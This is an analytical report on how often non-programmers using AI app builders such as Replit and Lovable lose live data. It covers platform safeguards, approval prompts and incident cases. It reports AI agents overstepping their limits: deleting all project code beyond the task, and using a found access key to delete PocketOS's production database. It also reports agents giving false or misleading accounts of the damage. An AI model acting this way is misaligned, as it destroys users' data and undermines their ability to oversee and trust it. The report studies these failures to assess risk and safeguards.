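Some of those 12 may have been glad the timesheet was deleted. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, whether or not the participant liked it, so 40.3% is not a rate of mistakes. But the prompt was clear, and a third of the group still approved a permanent deletion that nobody had requested.

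Another 35 participants could set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. For deletion, 29 chose "ask". Of the 29 who later saw the assistant's timesheet request, 17 approved it. People seem to want to decide each case themselves, but then tend to give permission. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so comparisons with the other groups are less reliable.

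Participants in these experiments were probably readier to refuse than ordinary users would be, because refusing was a normal part of the task. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were unrequested, and half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe. A salon owner might approve hundreds of harmless changes before the first dangerous one. Her situation is closer to that of Anthropic's testers after their fiftieth prompt, except that her prompts may arrive over months and she cares about the data.

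Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the testers, and this rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. But in one of Yan's groups, a model reviewed each action first and referred all seven unrequested ones to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them. Automatic review protects a non-programmer mainly when it blocks the action or finds a safer way, and much less when it asks the user to decide. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, but this only helps users who are able to do so.

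### What the owner knows about her data

The owner can still help supervise the agent because she knows things about the data that neither the agent nor a hired programmer could find in the database. Suppose the agent offers to merge two entries in the client table for Anna Berg at the same address. A programmer reading the SQL would confirm that it merges duplicates correctly, but the owner knows that the entries are for a mother and daughter with the same name, and that the daughter is allergic to a hair dye.

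The participants in Virk and Liu's study also used knowledge of their trade to find real flaws, and some of their technical criticism was sound. But they did so inconsistently, and they struggled most when a familiar fact was buried in a technical method. The marketers who forgot about holidays had the relevant knowledge but did not connect it to what they were reading. A prompt can make that connection for the owner by describing the consequence in her terms. She has a fair chance of noticing a mistake if the prompt is "This merges Anna Berg and Anna Berg", but almost no chance if it is "remove duplicate records".

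The disagreement over approval prompts therefore depends largely on whether a platform can reliably translate a database command into its consequences. If it can, the owner is often the best person to decide, and a few well-chosen prompts are worth having. Otherwise, she is approving a description that may not match the command. Simple deletions are easier to translate because the software can count the affected rows and show a few of them. Translation becomes much harder when the damage depends on earlier steps. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests that depended on a chain of several steps when shown the log, and 7 of 30 when shown the stated consequence.

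### Plans and explanations from the agent

A planning-only mode, such as Replit's Plan Mode, lets the owner review a few sentences about the whole change before the agent makes it, instead of judging each command. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people take plan review more seriously. Users may reject a plan because they dislike the design, so these figures don't show that plan review catches dangerous changes. The salon owner can also object to a line such as "replace the phone field with an email field".

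The owner's approval of a plan does not control what the agent does afterwards. In 50 of the reports Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent went beyond the scope of its task. One user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code. An owner would rightly have approved a plan to follow that instruction. A plan can also leave out a destructive step because the agent has not yet met the error that will lead to it. Planning is a good time for the owner to learn what a change is for, but she still needs some protection when the agent carries it out.

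She can ask during the planning conversation whether the change will delete anything her clients have entered, and the agent may well answer correctly. But the answer comes from the same system whose work she is trying to check. Among the reports in Zhong and colleagues' collection that show how the agent reacted to the damage, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. People are more likely to report bad experiences, so these are not rates for agents in general. Mancas and Mancas found smaller discrepancies in an app that was working fairly well. Google's tool reported that it had met all the requirements, but the query for students who owed money listed every student signed up for a trip. A panel in the app showed seven tables when the database had nine.

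A wrong explanation can be worse than none because explanations make people rely more on an AI's recommendations even when they are incorrect, as Virk and Liu note from earlier research. Hossain and colleagues avoid using the agent's own account by having a separate program record the commands that actually run, track which data went into which file and build the consequence statement from that record. In a test without human participants, the program detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and the user would have received no warning about the rest.

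### Settings that owners leave alone

An owner also supervises the agent through settings that determine whether it must ask for permission. Little direct evidence exists on how non-programmers handle settings that affect data loss, but a finding about data exposure is relevant. In May 2026 the security firm Red Access reported about 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. Some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. About 5,000 of the assets contained sensitive corporate data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*. One app, built for a hospital, contained summaries of conversations between doctors and patients.

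The companies disputed what this shows. Masad replied for Replit that users choose whether an app is public and can change this with a single click. Base44 argued that the owners of two of the apps had deliberately made them public. The companies' objection is reasonable for the larger number, since most websites are supposed to be public. Red Access also did not establish how many owners had found and changed the setting, so the finding can't be turned into a rate. The 5,000 sensitive cases are harder to explain as deliberate choices, and some of the apps that Axios had viewed went offline after the companies heard about them. The most likely explanation for many of the 5,000 is that the owner did not know they could choose whether the app was public.

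Claude Code's users, who are mostly developers, change their settings, often to get fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for the most powerful kind of command. An owner who never opens the settings page won't make that mistake. If she uses Lovable, the agent refuses to drop columns by default, which protects her even if she never reads a prompt.

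## Do non-programmers lose data more often than programmers?

A salon owner who can't tell whether a command is dangerous may still be safer than a programmer if her platform keeps dangerous commands away from her data. Nobody has measured whether her lack of skill or the platform's protection matters more. The answer could also depend on whether losses are counted per user, per app or per agent task (one request that the agent works on until it stops). A programmer who gives an agent dozens of tasks a week has far more chances to lose data than an owner who asks for a change every other day, so the programmer could easily lose data more often per year but less often per task.

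### A model of expected loss

A simple formula separates the things that could differ between the two groups:

Expected loss per year = N × p × [r × C + (1 − r) × L]

N is the number of agent tasks per year, p is the chance that a task leads to a destructive action on live data, and r is the chance of getting the data back in time to be useful. If code from a task deletes appointments a month later, that deletion counts toward p. C is the cost of a recovery, including the hours spent and any business lost in the meantime. L is the cost when recovery fails or comes too late.

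All the inputs in this table are invented.

| | Salon owner | Programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks per year (N) | 200 | 2,000 |
| Chance per task of a destructive action on live data (p) | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of recovery in time (r) | 60% | 90% |
| Cost of a recovery (C) | $300 | $100 |
| Cost without recovery (L) | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Destructive actions per year | 0.1 | 0.2 |
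| Unrecovered losses per year | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Expected loss per year | $338 | $178 |

The owner's 200 tasks a year lead to an expected 200 × 1/2,000 = 0.1 destructive actions, or one every ten years. Each costs her an average of 0.6 × $300 + 0.4 × $8,000 = $3,380, so her expected loss is $338 a year.

In this example, the programmer suffers twice as many destructive actions a year as the owner but half as many unrecovered losses, though each of the owner's tasks is five times as likely to cause a destructive action. The comparison depends heavily on p, the chance of a destructive action per task. If the owner's platform lowered her p to the programmer's, her expected loss would fall to about $68 a year, well below the programmer's $178. Expected loss is an average, and most owners would lose nothing in a given year while a few would lose $8,000.

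Skill affects most of these terms, though not always in the programmer's favour. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, professional developers spent more hours a week vibe coding than non-developers, so they probably give their agents more tasks. They were about twice as likely to use vibe coding for production work in their jobs (33% against 17%). Non-developers mostly built things for themselves or as a hobby, and a hobby project without users has no live data to lose.

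Programmers should have a better chance of recovery because they are more likely to notice a missing database table and to know where a copy might be. But the 90% in the table may be too high. Zhong and colleagues could determine whether the user could undo the harm in some of their reports of file damage, which came mostly from programmers' tools. In these cases, recovery was easy in 31% and took substantial effort in 29%, while some or all of the harm was permanent in 40%. These figures may overstate permanent data loss, because they include leaked passwords, which can't be undone, and because people are probably more likely to report a permanent loss than one they quickly reversed.

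Skill has the least effect on L. A list of 3,000 clients is worth the same to a salon whoever built its app.

### Incident databases, bug reports and forums

A researcher who wanted to replace the invented numbers with real ones might start with the public databases of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists the deletion of Lemkin's data as a single incident with five reports. Its *Railway API* page lists the deletion of a production database at PocketOS, a small software company, with three reports. These pages provide only one case from each group, which is too few to compare how often non-programmers and programmers lose data.

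*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a larger catalogue, with 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. Most concern attacks or security flaws, but 92 are failures that no attacker triggered, and 87 of those harmed someone. The registry's categories cover the system, the course of the event and the evidence for it. They do not appear to include whether the user could program, so nobody could use them to separate programmers' failures from non-programmers' among the 92.

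Kumar and colleagues also warn against calculating failure rates from their records, because they don't know how many agents were running without incident. Even the share of records with real harm depends on which websites they include. It was 24% among the cases in which a generative AI system acted, but 40% when they left out the ten websites that had supplied the most records. They compare the registry to NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation, which collects accounts of individual events but does not estimate how common they are.

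The catalogues also use the term "data loss" loosely. The AI Incident Database describes Lemkin's case as having reportedly caused "significant data loss", and Kumar and colleagues use it as their example of an event with "real data loss", although he recovered his records within about a day. Counting such entries would be closer to counting deletions than losses.

For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues that users had filed on GitHub about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 as genuine safety failures. Of these, 134 involved destructive operations and 170 led to data loss. In one example, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, so the 170 cases presumably include lost code as well as lost records. Those cases make up about 1% of the issues collected, but this doesn't measure how often tasks go wrong. The issues also come from places where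 programmers report problems, and a non-programmer, such as a salon owner who has lost her bookings, is unlikely to open a GitHub issue.

She is more likely to use a platform's own forum, and the reports on Replit's forum show how little such posts can establish:

- In *Replit Agent*, a user complains of losing "precious data" because the agent changed the database without asking. The user wants it to ask for confirmation and leave migrations for a person to run. Someone who writes about migration scripts and the rules files of other coding tools may well be a programmer.
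- In *LOL, "I have some concerning news about your existing data"... Database gone*, the agent reported that every table was empty after a migration, and that it had put a default user into the users table. The owner had copies elsewhere. The agent had just created another database, so the original may still have held the data.
- In *Help! Lost my DB connection*, the owner of an app with active users writes that the database is gone and the backups don't work. But the published app was still running, and the error message, that a database "role" did not exist, usually points to a login problem.
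- contact1576 (2026), in *Replit-managed Neon DB locked out after agent ran ALTER ROLE*, reported an app that had been down for more than ten hours without a response from support. The author later deleted the post. Its title describes a lockout, which can leave all the data intact.

The forum also lists a thread from April 2026 called "Big trouble, my data is lost", with 11 views and no replies. None of these five threads is a confirmed case of a non-programmer permanently losing data. That doesn't show such losses are rare, because forum posts almost never contain enough information to confirm them.

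Fawzy and colleagues surveyed 54 people at each experience level, which comes close to comparing non-programmers with programmers, but they did not ask whether people had lost data. The sources reviewed in *Vibe Coding in Software Development* report similar outcomes for novices and experts, but the review did not compare the two groups directly. The platforms do not appear to publish figures for restores.

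### Losses that nobody reports

Public reports of data loss are skewed towards people with an audience. Lemkin's posts reached newspapers around the world, while a forum post titled "Big trouble, my data is lost" had 11 views. A complaint about $1,500 in charges on the same forum had 544 views. Few people would post about a small loss, such as ten missing appointments, so these losses rarely appear in public reports.

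Some losses go unnoticed. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when the user found out, 83% of users noticed the harm at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. We know about the last group only because security researchers described those cases, which mostly involve stolen passwords. No researcher is examining the salon's database, so if an update deletes clients' allergy notes and the booking page still looks normal, the loss may never be counted.

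Most of these biases probably hide non-programmers' losses more than programmers'. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 205 came from GitHub and only 25 from product forums. A non-programmer is also less able to tell a deletion from a broken page, and may complain only to the platform's support team, whose records are private. Press coverage may instead overrepresent non-programmers, because an amateur whose AI deleted everything makes a better story than an engineer who restored a backup. Correcting for these biases would require knowing how large they are.

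The number of apps at risk is also unknown. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examined 8,695 web apps built almost entirely with Claude Code or Lovable and found that 984 (11.3%) were publicly deployed. If the same share of the 60 million projects that Lovable claims were deployed, nearly seven million apps would be live. But the sample contains only open-source projects with documentation and at least ten rounds of changes, so it leaves out most abandoned experiments and all private business apps. Some of the deployed apps may also store no data.

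### Less review, but also less access

The first argument that non-programmers lose data more often is that they review the agent's changes less carefully. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* observed 13 professionals using coding agents, nine of whom carefully reviewed every change. Some of the non-developers surveyed by Fawzy and colleagues never check the code. If careful review catches even half of the dangerous changes, it halves p.

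The survey evidence is less clear than this contrast suggests. When Fawzy and colleagues asked people whether they agreed that they ran AI-generated code without checking it first, developers and non-developers did not differ significantly. The groups did differ in how often they said they checked, but that difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for how long and how intensively people had been vibe coding and how much they coded without AI. People who coded more without AI checked more often, and 46% of the non-developers never coded without it. This suggests that checking depends more on practice than on whether people call themselves developers, so an owner who has never written code may still be less likely to check.

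The argument also depends on where changes are tested. A programmer normally tests them on a development database, while the salon owner on Lovable tests them on her real bookings, which a faulty feature can delete or overwrite.

The opposite argument is that app-building agents can reach fewer of the user's files. Claude Code, Cursor and similar tools often run on the programmer's own computer with the programmer's permissions. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, 42% of the harm fell outside the project the agent was working on, affecting system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords. Agents erased home directories and entire drives. An app-building agent runs on the platform's servers and can't normally reach files on the salon owner's laptop, such as her family photos.

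This advantage is smaller if the comparison covers only live data. A programmer who loses a folder of personal files has suffered a serious loss, but their customers' records may be untouched. The risk to those records depends mainly on which credentials the agent can find. According to Replit's *Production databases*, its agent cannot modify the production database. A programmer's computer, however, may hold keys to several production systems, some in files the programmer has forgotten.

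Programmers can also switch off more protections. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for permission. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A salon owner using Lovable can remove some restrictions too, but no setting lets her give its agent unrestricted access to her computer.

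### Losses in programmers' tools

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor, a code editor for programmers, was working on a routine task in the company's test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. According to a post by the founder, Jer Crane, quoted in Financial Express' *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'*, the agent found another access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the production database and its backups, and deleting it took nine seconds.

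Crane ran a software company, but he did not know that the key he had created to manage web domains could also delete volumes, so he did not know what the agent was able to do. Lemkin similarly did not know that his preview shared a database with his published app. But Crane's agent could reach the data this way only because it could search through files and find a key to the production system. Replit's agent would have no such key to find unless the owner had given it one.

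Accounts of what PocketOS lost differ. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that, according to Crane, customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some could not find records for people arriving to collect cars. The article does not mention a recovery. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". But Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway restored the data, "apparently in full".

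Accounts also conflict on how long the recovery took. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the data was restored about 30 minutes after Cooper became involved. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible, and by his account Cooper had already replied to him on X. The data was probably gone for well over a day. Even if every record eventually came back, this was data loss for the rental companies whose customers were already at the desk, because some records came back too late to help them.

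The evidence for another recent case is much weaker. In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported the claim after the post had been deleted. The claim may well be true, but it is one unverified case from an unknown number of users, so it is little help in estimating how often data loss happens.

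*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares the deletions at SaaStr and PocketOS with one at DataTalks.Club in February 2026. There, a coding agent moving the site's infrastructure deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from an internal copy. In all three cases, a system the agent couldn't reach had preserved the data. The people using programmers' tools depended on a hosting company's staff to recover it, rather than on their own skill, whereas Lemkin could use his platform's rollback.

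Getting help from those staff may depend partly on who is asking. Crane reached Railway's chief executive through a public post on X, and Replit's chief executive contacted Lemkin. The user contact1576 reported waiting more than ten hours without an answer. An unknown salon owner may therefore be less likely to recover their data than Crane or Lemkin, for reasons that have little to do with programming.

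### Data that would settle the question

The available evidence is enough to compare what can go wrong for each group, but not how often it does. A non-programmer on Replit is probably less likely to suffer a direct deletion than a programmer whose agent can find production keys. On a platform with a single database, a non-programmer is probably at higher risk than a programmer who tests on a separate copy. After a loss, non-programmers seem more likely to notice late or miss a way to recover the data. All three judgements are inferences from how the tools work and how people use them.

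The cleanest test would compare programmers and non-programmers on the same platform, so that both groups had the same agent, database and backups. Replit could do this, since it has many users of both kinds. It could ask a sample of them what code they can read, then count how many of their agent tasks deleted rows or dropped columns in a production database. It could also record how many of these changes the owner reversed, and how quickly.

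Counting only restores would miss owners who never noticed a loss, didn't know they could restore the data, or found out after the recovery window had closed. On Replit's Core plan, that window is seven days for a production database. Logs would look much the same whether an owner asked the agent to clear out last year's appointments or the agent did it unasked, so the platform would have to ask some owners whether they had meant to delete the data.

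Comparing programmers and non-programmers on the same platform would isolate the effect of skill, but it would not show whether a salon owner on Replit is less likely to lose data than a programmer using Cursor. For that, researchers would need comparable figures from programmers' tools, including the number of tasks and whether the agent had access to live data.

An independent survey could avoid relying on the companies, but it would have to be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of programmers and 2% of non-programmers lose live data in a year. A survey would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A survey with 54 people per group, like the one by Fawzy and colleagues, would be expected to find about one loss among the non-programmers and one or none among the programmers. Even the larger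 survey would count only losses that people had noticed.

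## Keeping the agent's changes away from live data

A platform can make data loss less likely by limiting what the agent can do to the live database, without having to teach its customers anything. Replit does this mainly by keeping two databases, and Lovable mainly by restricting migrations.

Replit's agent can't modify the production database, whose structure changes only when the owner publishes the app. Lovable's agent normally works in the database that customers are using, but by default it won't drop or rename a table or column there. According to Lovable, it also refuses to change the type of data a column holds or to add a required column without a default value. Adding such a column would stop the published app from saving new records, such as bookings, because its older code doesn't fill in that column.

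Lovable moved partway towards Replit's design in November 2026. Until then, its drafts (copies of a project for trying out changes) all used the live database. Now a draft on Lovable's built-in backend usually has its own database, filled with example data. But Lovable describes drafts as optional, and an owner who keeps typing her requests into the main chat is still working on the database that holds her real bookings.

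### Renaming a column that holds 3,000 phone numbers

Suppose the salon's client table has 3,000 rows, each with a phone number, and the owner asks the agent to rename the "phone" column to "mobile". The right SQL command is `ALTER TABLE clients RENAME COLUMN phone TO mobile`, which changes the column's name without changing the phone numbers.

On Replit, the agent runs that command in the development database. When the owner publishes the app, a tool called drizzle-kit compares the structure of that database with the structure of the production database. The comparison can't show whether she wants "phone" renamed or replaced by an empty "mobile" column. The documentation of Sadie, a small software project that uses the same family of tools, warns that one of the tools' commands assumes a replacement and drops the data. According to the course page *Production-safe migrations*, drizzle-kit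 can ask the programmer instead, but a wrong answer means "silent data loss". Replit asks the owner, and if she does not confirm the rename, her 3,000 numbers are deleted from the production database.

She can check her answer without reading SQL. Before approving the change, she can create what Replit calls a publish preview, a temporary copy of the live app and its data with the change made. If she opens the client list there and every mobile number is blank, her answer was wrong. This works only if she looks at a page that shows the numbers, and an app that uses them only to send reminders may not have one.

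In Lovable's main chat, the agent copies the 3,000 numbers into a new "mobile" column and keeps "phone", so the owner has no question to answer. However, until she publishes again, the published app runs the old code, which saves new numbers in "phone". If 12 new clients book in the meantime, their "mobile" entries may be blank after she publishes, unless the agent copies the numbers again. The 12 numbers are still in "phone", so the agent can recover them if she notices the gap. Programmers usually avoid this problem by having the app write to both columns for a while.

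| What happens | Numbers in "phone" afterwards | Numbers in "mobile" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, owner confirms the rename | Column gone | 3,000 |
| Replit, owner does not confirm it | Column gone | 0 |
| Lovable, default settings | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Lovable, owner lets the agent rename directly | Column gone | 3,000 |

In the last row, the numbers are safe, but the published booking form still looks for "phone", so it may stop working until she publishes the new version.

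Lovable's default is better for someone who can't judge a migration, since a mistake leaves the original numbers intact. But after a few years the client table may contain several abandoned columns with outdated copies of people's details. If a client asks the salon to delete her number, the owner has to remove it from both columns, and she may not know the old one exists.

### What the restrictions do not cover

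Lovable's list of refusals doesn't cover changes to rows, and the agent can write to them. Lovable suggests attaching a spreadsheet in the chat and asking the agent to add its contents to a table, and copying 3,000 phone numbers into a new column also means writing to 3,000 rows. If the owner asks the agent to put every number into international format and it drops a digit from each, the table's structure stays the same, so none of the refusals applies.

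Lovable's closest thing to a rule about database rows applies to drafts that share the live backend. Lovable says that when an action in such a draft is "harder to undo", the agent explains it and asks the owner to confirm. Deleting rows presumably counts, because Lovable warns that people who delete rows by hand can't undo it, but overwriting rows may not count. It is also unclear whether the agent has to ask in the main chat. An owner should assume that Lovable's agent can delete and overwrite her clients' records, and that she has at most an approval prompt to protect them.

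Replit's restriction protects the production database that Replit manages, but an app can also use an outside database, such as one hosted by the company Supabase. The app connects to it with a connection string, which contains the database's address and usually its password. Owners keep these strings in a panel called Secrets. Replit tells owners who are unsure which database their app uses to look there, and says the agent can check Secrets too. The ban on modifying production does not seem to cover outside databases, so an owner whose preview and published app share one faces the same risk Lemkin did. Some people connected outside databases because Replit used to offer only one database, and depending on how they set them up, they may now have less protection than people who kept the default.

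The agent can also change which database an app uses. In the forum thread *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user reports that Replit "lost my production database by connecting to a different production database", and that it took eight hours to find and recover the right one. This is one person's account, and the post does not explain how the connection changed. But an agent can make such a mistake without writing to production data, just by changing which database the app connects to. Any records that customers add before someone notices would then go into the wrong database.

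Under either platform's restrictions, the published app can still delete data, as the midnight clean-up did. An app that takes bookings has to be able to cancel them, so its code needs permission to change rows.

A draft has its own database but shares the app's connected services, and Lovable warns that requests to these services from a draft are real. For example, if the salon's booking page adds appointments to an online calendar, the owner could delete a real calendar entry by canceling a made-up booking in a draft, depending on how the agent wrote the feature.

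The setting that lifts Lovable's restriction is called "Execute backward incompatible database migrations", a name that will mean little to most non-programmers. Someone whose requests are repeatedly refused may choose its "Always allow" option just to finish the task.

Sometimes the restriction passes the dangerous task to the owner. When a draft shares the live backend and the agent can't make a change just by adding to the database, Lovable has the agent send her to the SQL editor to make it herself. She can't write SQL, so she will probably ask the agent or another chatbot for a command and paste it in. The editor asks for confirmation before running commands such as "DROP" or "DELETE", but she is poorly equipped to judge them. Lovable also doesn't save the change in the project's migration files, so a programmer she hires later won't find it there.

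A hired programmer's database changes can also take effect unexpectedly. Lovable can synchronize a project with a Git repository, where programmers keep shared code. On projects with the current set-up, if a freelancer adds a properly registered migration file there, Lovable applies it the next time the agent changes the database structure, even weeks later. An owner who asks for a birthday column might also trigger a change the freelancer had forgotten. If any command in the batch fails, Lovable cancels the whole batch, which protects against half-finished changes but not against a forgotten migration that runs as written.

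### Publishing a change

With separate databases, a risky change doesn't reach live data until the owner publishes. Replit lists several kinds of change that need care at that point. Converting a column to another type can fail if some existing values don't fit the new type. A rule that every phone number must be unique conflicts with a client list in which a mother and daughter share a number. A failed change is safer than one that succeeds by deleting the data that doesn't fit.

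Replit's publishing tool does not copy some features of the development database to production, including triggers, which are instructions that the database carries out automatically when data changes. If an owner asks the agent to archive every deleted appointment, the agent might use a trigger to do it. The archive would then work in testing but be missing from the live app, unless the agent set it up there another way.

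Even experienced people have found this step hard to predict. In *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a forum user who began working with databases in 1989 wanted to turn a free-text field into a fixed list of options. The existing entries had to be converted at the same time as the code changed, but the user could find no way to do that on Replit and thought publishing would probably break the data. Replit's production databases were still in beta then, so the process may have improved since.

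Another participant in the thread had 84 tables in development and 71 in production, and wanted a migration script to handle the difference. A setting was supposed to keep Replit's own tool from changing the production structure, but the publishing screen still showed a list of conflicts with a "Submit" button. The user asked Replit whether clicking it would change the production database, a question few non-programmers would know to ask, and had not heard back when writing the post.

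Lovable's new drafts have a similar problem, except that the database structure can change before the owner publishes. *Now you can explore any idea in parallel without touching what's live* (2026), Lovable's announcement of 16 November, says that nothing goes live until she accepts a draft and then publishes. According to Lovable's changelog, which is more accurate, accepting a draft applies its database changes to the live database before she publishes. Until she publishes, visitors keep using the old version of the app with the changed database. If the draft renamed "phone", the old booking form may fail, so the drafts guide advises publishing straight after accepting such a change.

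According to the announcement, owners who accept a draft can still go back by choosing an earlier version from the project's history. But Lovable explains that this restores the code and backend functions, not the database. Lovable also doesn't back up the database when an owner accepts a draft, and recommends exporting a copy first. Someone who has read only the announcement could accept a draft that removes a column, expecting to restore it with one click.

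Lovable's older drafts were less separate from live data but had stricter limits on what could reach the live database. In September 2026, *Explore changes with drafts* described every draft as using real data, so a careless test could damage a client's record, but the agent could not remove or rename a column while working in a draft. The current guide tells owners to ask what a draft "renames or removes" before accepting it, which implies that some drafts now can. Lovable's database guide still says that accepting a draft never removes or renames columns, apparently because it describes the older design. It isn't clear how far the default refusal to drop or rename columns applies inside a draft with its own database. If it doesn't apply there, accepting a draft became more dangerous with the November change, although testing became safer.

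### Keeping track of two databases

With two databases, an owner can also look for data in the wrong one. Lovable offered separate test and live databases in a beta called Test and Live, which it described in May 2026 as a way to "prevent accidental changes to production data". In *Supabase dual-DB gotcha*, Jakub writes that he asked Lovable's agent to add some records and it confirmed that it had, but his live app still showed an empty list. He spent two hours looking for the fault before finding the records in the test database.

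Jakub works at a company that runs about a dozen apps on Lovable. He knew how to inspect a query and check access rules, and he eventually found the switch between the two databases. The salon owner would probably tell the agent that the clients are missing. If it adds them to the test database again, she will have two copies there and none in the live database. Nothing has been lost so far, but she may start entering new clients by hand and end up with part of her list in each database.

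Replit users run into the same confusion. In *Database Sync after deployment*, a user noticed that data they thought they had added was missing from production. Another user explained that Replit can copy rows from development when an app is first published, but that later updates carry over only the structure. For people who don't need their production data, that user suggested deleting the production database and creating a new one from development, and warned that this loses whatever was in production. This is fine for an app still being tested, but it would erase every booking the salon had taken since it opened the page. Replit keeps a deleted database for seven days, and only its support staff can restore it.

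The agent may be confused about the databases as well. The user whose app was connected to the wrong database had been correcting the agent for months, and had recorded in the project's replit.md file that development and production were separate. The agent still claimed that they were the same and advised the user on that basis. In one case it had been adding records to the development database, where they would have stayed after publishing. The agent said that it sometimes relies on a plausible assumption instead of checking, but that explanation deserves no more trust than the one Lemkin got, and the user's frustration is better evidence. Replit's restriction can stop a confused agent from writing to production, but it can't stop the agent from misinforming the owner about where her data is.

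Owners who connect their own Supabase database to Lovable have to separate test data from live data themselves. In *How do you manage Dev vs Prod in Lovable?*, Orrù, who had never coded before and had one Supabase database, asked how to undo a bad change to its tables without hurting production. Lovable's *What if I want to test changes to my database* recommends creating a second Supabase project, connecting a second Lovable project to it, and then applying the tested changes to the real pair. If the owner applies them by giving the agent the same instructions again, the agent may make changes that weren't tested. Lovable's new drafts don't separate the data either, because a draft of a project that uses the owner's own Supabase database still shares its live data.

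### Deadlines for moving data

A platform that changes how it stores data may also ask customers to move their data. On Replit, copied apps shared databases with their originals, so two owners could have been running separate businesses on the same tables. Before shutting down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, Replit asked customers to move their data and warned of permanent data loss for those who did not act in time.

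The instructions cover two situations. In the first, the right data already appears in the app's database panel, and the owner can publish again and tick two options, one to create a production database and one to copy the development data into it. Replit warns that this copy overwrites any data already in production. An owner who follows the instructions but misjudges which database is current could therefore replace newer records with old ones.

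If the panel doesn't show the data, she has to do much more:

1. Find the connection string of the original app's database, and compare it with the one her published app uses.
2. Open the Shell, a window for typed commands, and run a program called pg_dump to export the data.
3. Delete the old connection string from Secrets and reload the database panel.
4. Run pg_restore in the Shell to load the export into her own development database.
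5. Publish again with the two options from the simpler case.

Replit also advises a maintenance window if people are still using the app, since the export would not include bookings that arrive after it. The command in step 4 drops matching tables before restoring them, so running it on the wrong database would delete that database's versions of those tables. A programmer would find these steps tedious, but a non-programmer would have to run commands she can't read on the only copy of her data, with a deadline, and her best source of help might be an agent that sometimes confuses one database with another.

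On 23 October 2026 Lovable retired its Test and Live beta, leaving each project with its Live database. Many owners didn't have to do anything, because their data was already in Live or they had no data worth keeping. Those with data in both databases had to decide what to move to Live. Lovable warned that publishing would copy the database structure but not customer records, accounts or files.

Owners whose data was all in Test faced the greatest risk. After 23 October their apps would run on an empty Live database and look as if someone had deleted everything. Lovable promised to contact anyone whose published app was reading from Test. It also offered to restore detached Test databases on request until 1 December, when it was due to delete them permanently. Its backups were to last 30 days, until about 22 November. Someone with a seasonal business, such as a Christmas market, could easily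 have opened the app in December and found it empty after the deadline for requesting a restore had passed.

These deadlines can lead to data loss without any mistake by an agent. The platforms had some reason to involve their customers. Replit could not tell which records in a shared database belonged to which business, and Lovable pointed out that only the owner knew what was in each of her databases. When the choice was simpler, Replit did the work itself, and it now moves development databases to new infrastructure when an owner opens her app. But Lovable could have chosen a schedule that was easier on owners. It retired Test and Live while telling them that drafts would not give them a second database, then gave most drafts a second database 24 days later. There seem to be no figures on how many people lost data in either move.

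### Making the dangerous action impossible

Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that warnings are the wrong protection and that a tool should make catastrophic actions impossible. He works for Prisma, which makes database software for programmers. Older tools, including Prisma's, had commands that could wipe a database and relied on warnings to prevent accidents. Madden points out that the warning often names the option that switches it off, so an agent trying to finish a task adds the option and carries on. He cites a case in which an agent asked to change one field dropped 87 tables from the production database its project was connected to.

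The argument is persuasive, and it fits the evidence that people approve most of the dangerous commands an agent asks to run. But Madden is also selling the solution. His article announces Prisma 8, which has no command for resetting a database, and it offers anecdotes but no measured comparison. The word "impossible" is also too strong. Prisma 8 still allows destructive changes if someone accepts them, although it first lists exactly what they will destroy. Madden also concedes that no tool can stop a program that has the keys to a database from connecting directly and running any command. PocketOS lost its database in much this way, after the agent found a key.

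Bytebase, which also sells database tools, argues instead that database changes written by agents need a checkpoint before production, similar to code review. That suits a company with engineers who can read a migration. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend allowing harmless actions automatically and controlling irreversible ones much more strictly, with two people or an emergency override required to delete data. Only one person manages the salon's app. Even if she gave a friend access to the project, the friend's review would be optional, because anyone who can edit a Lovable project can accept a draft without approval.

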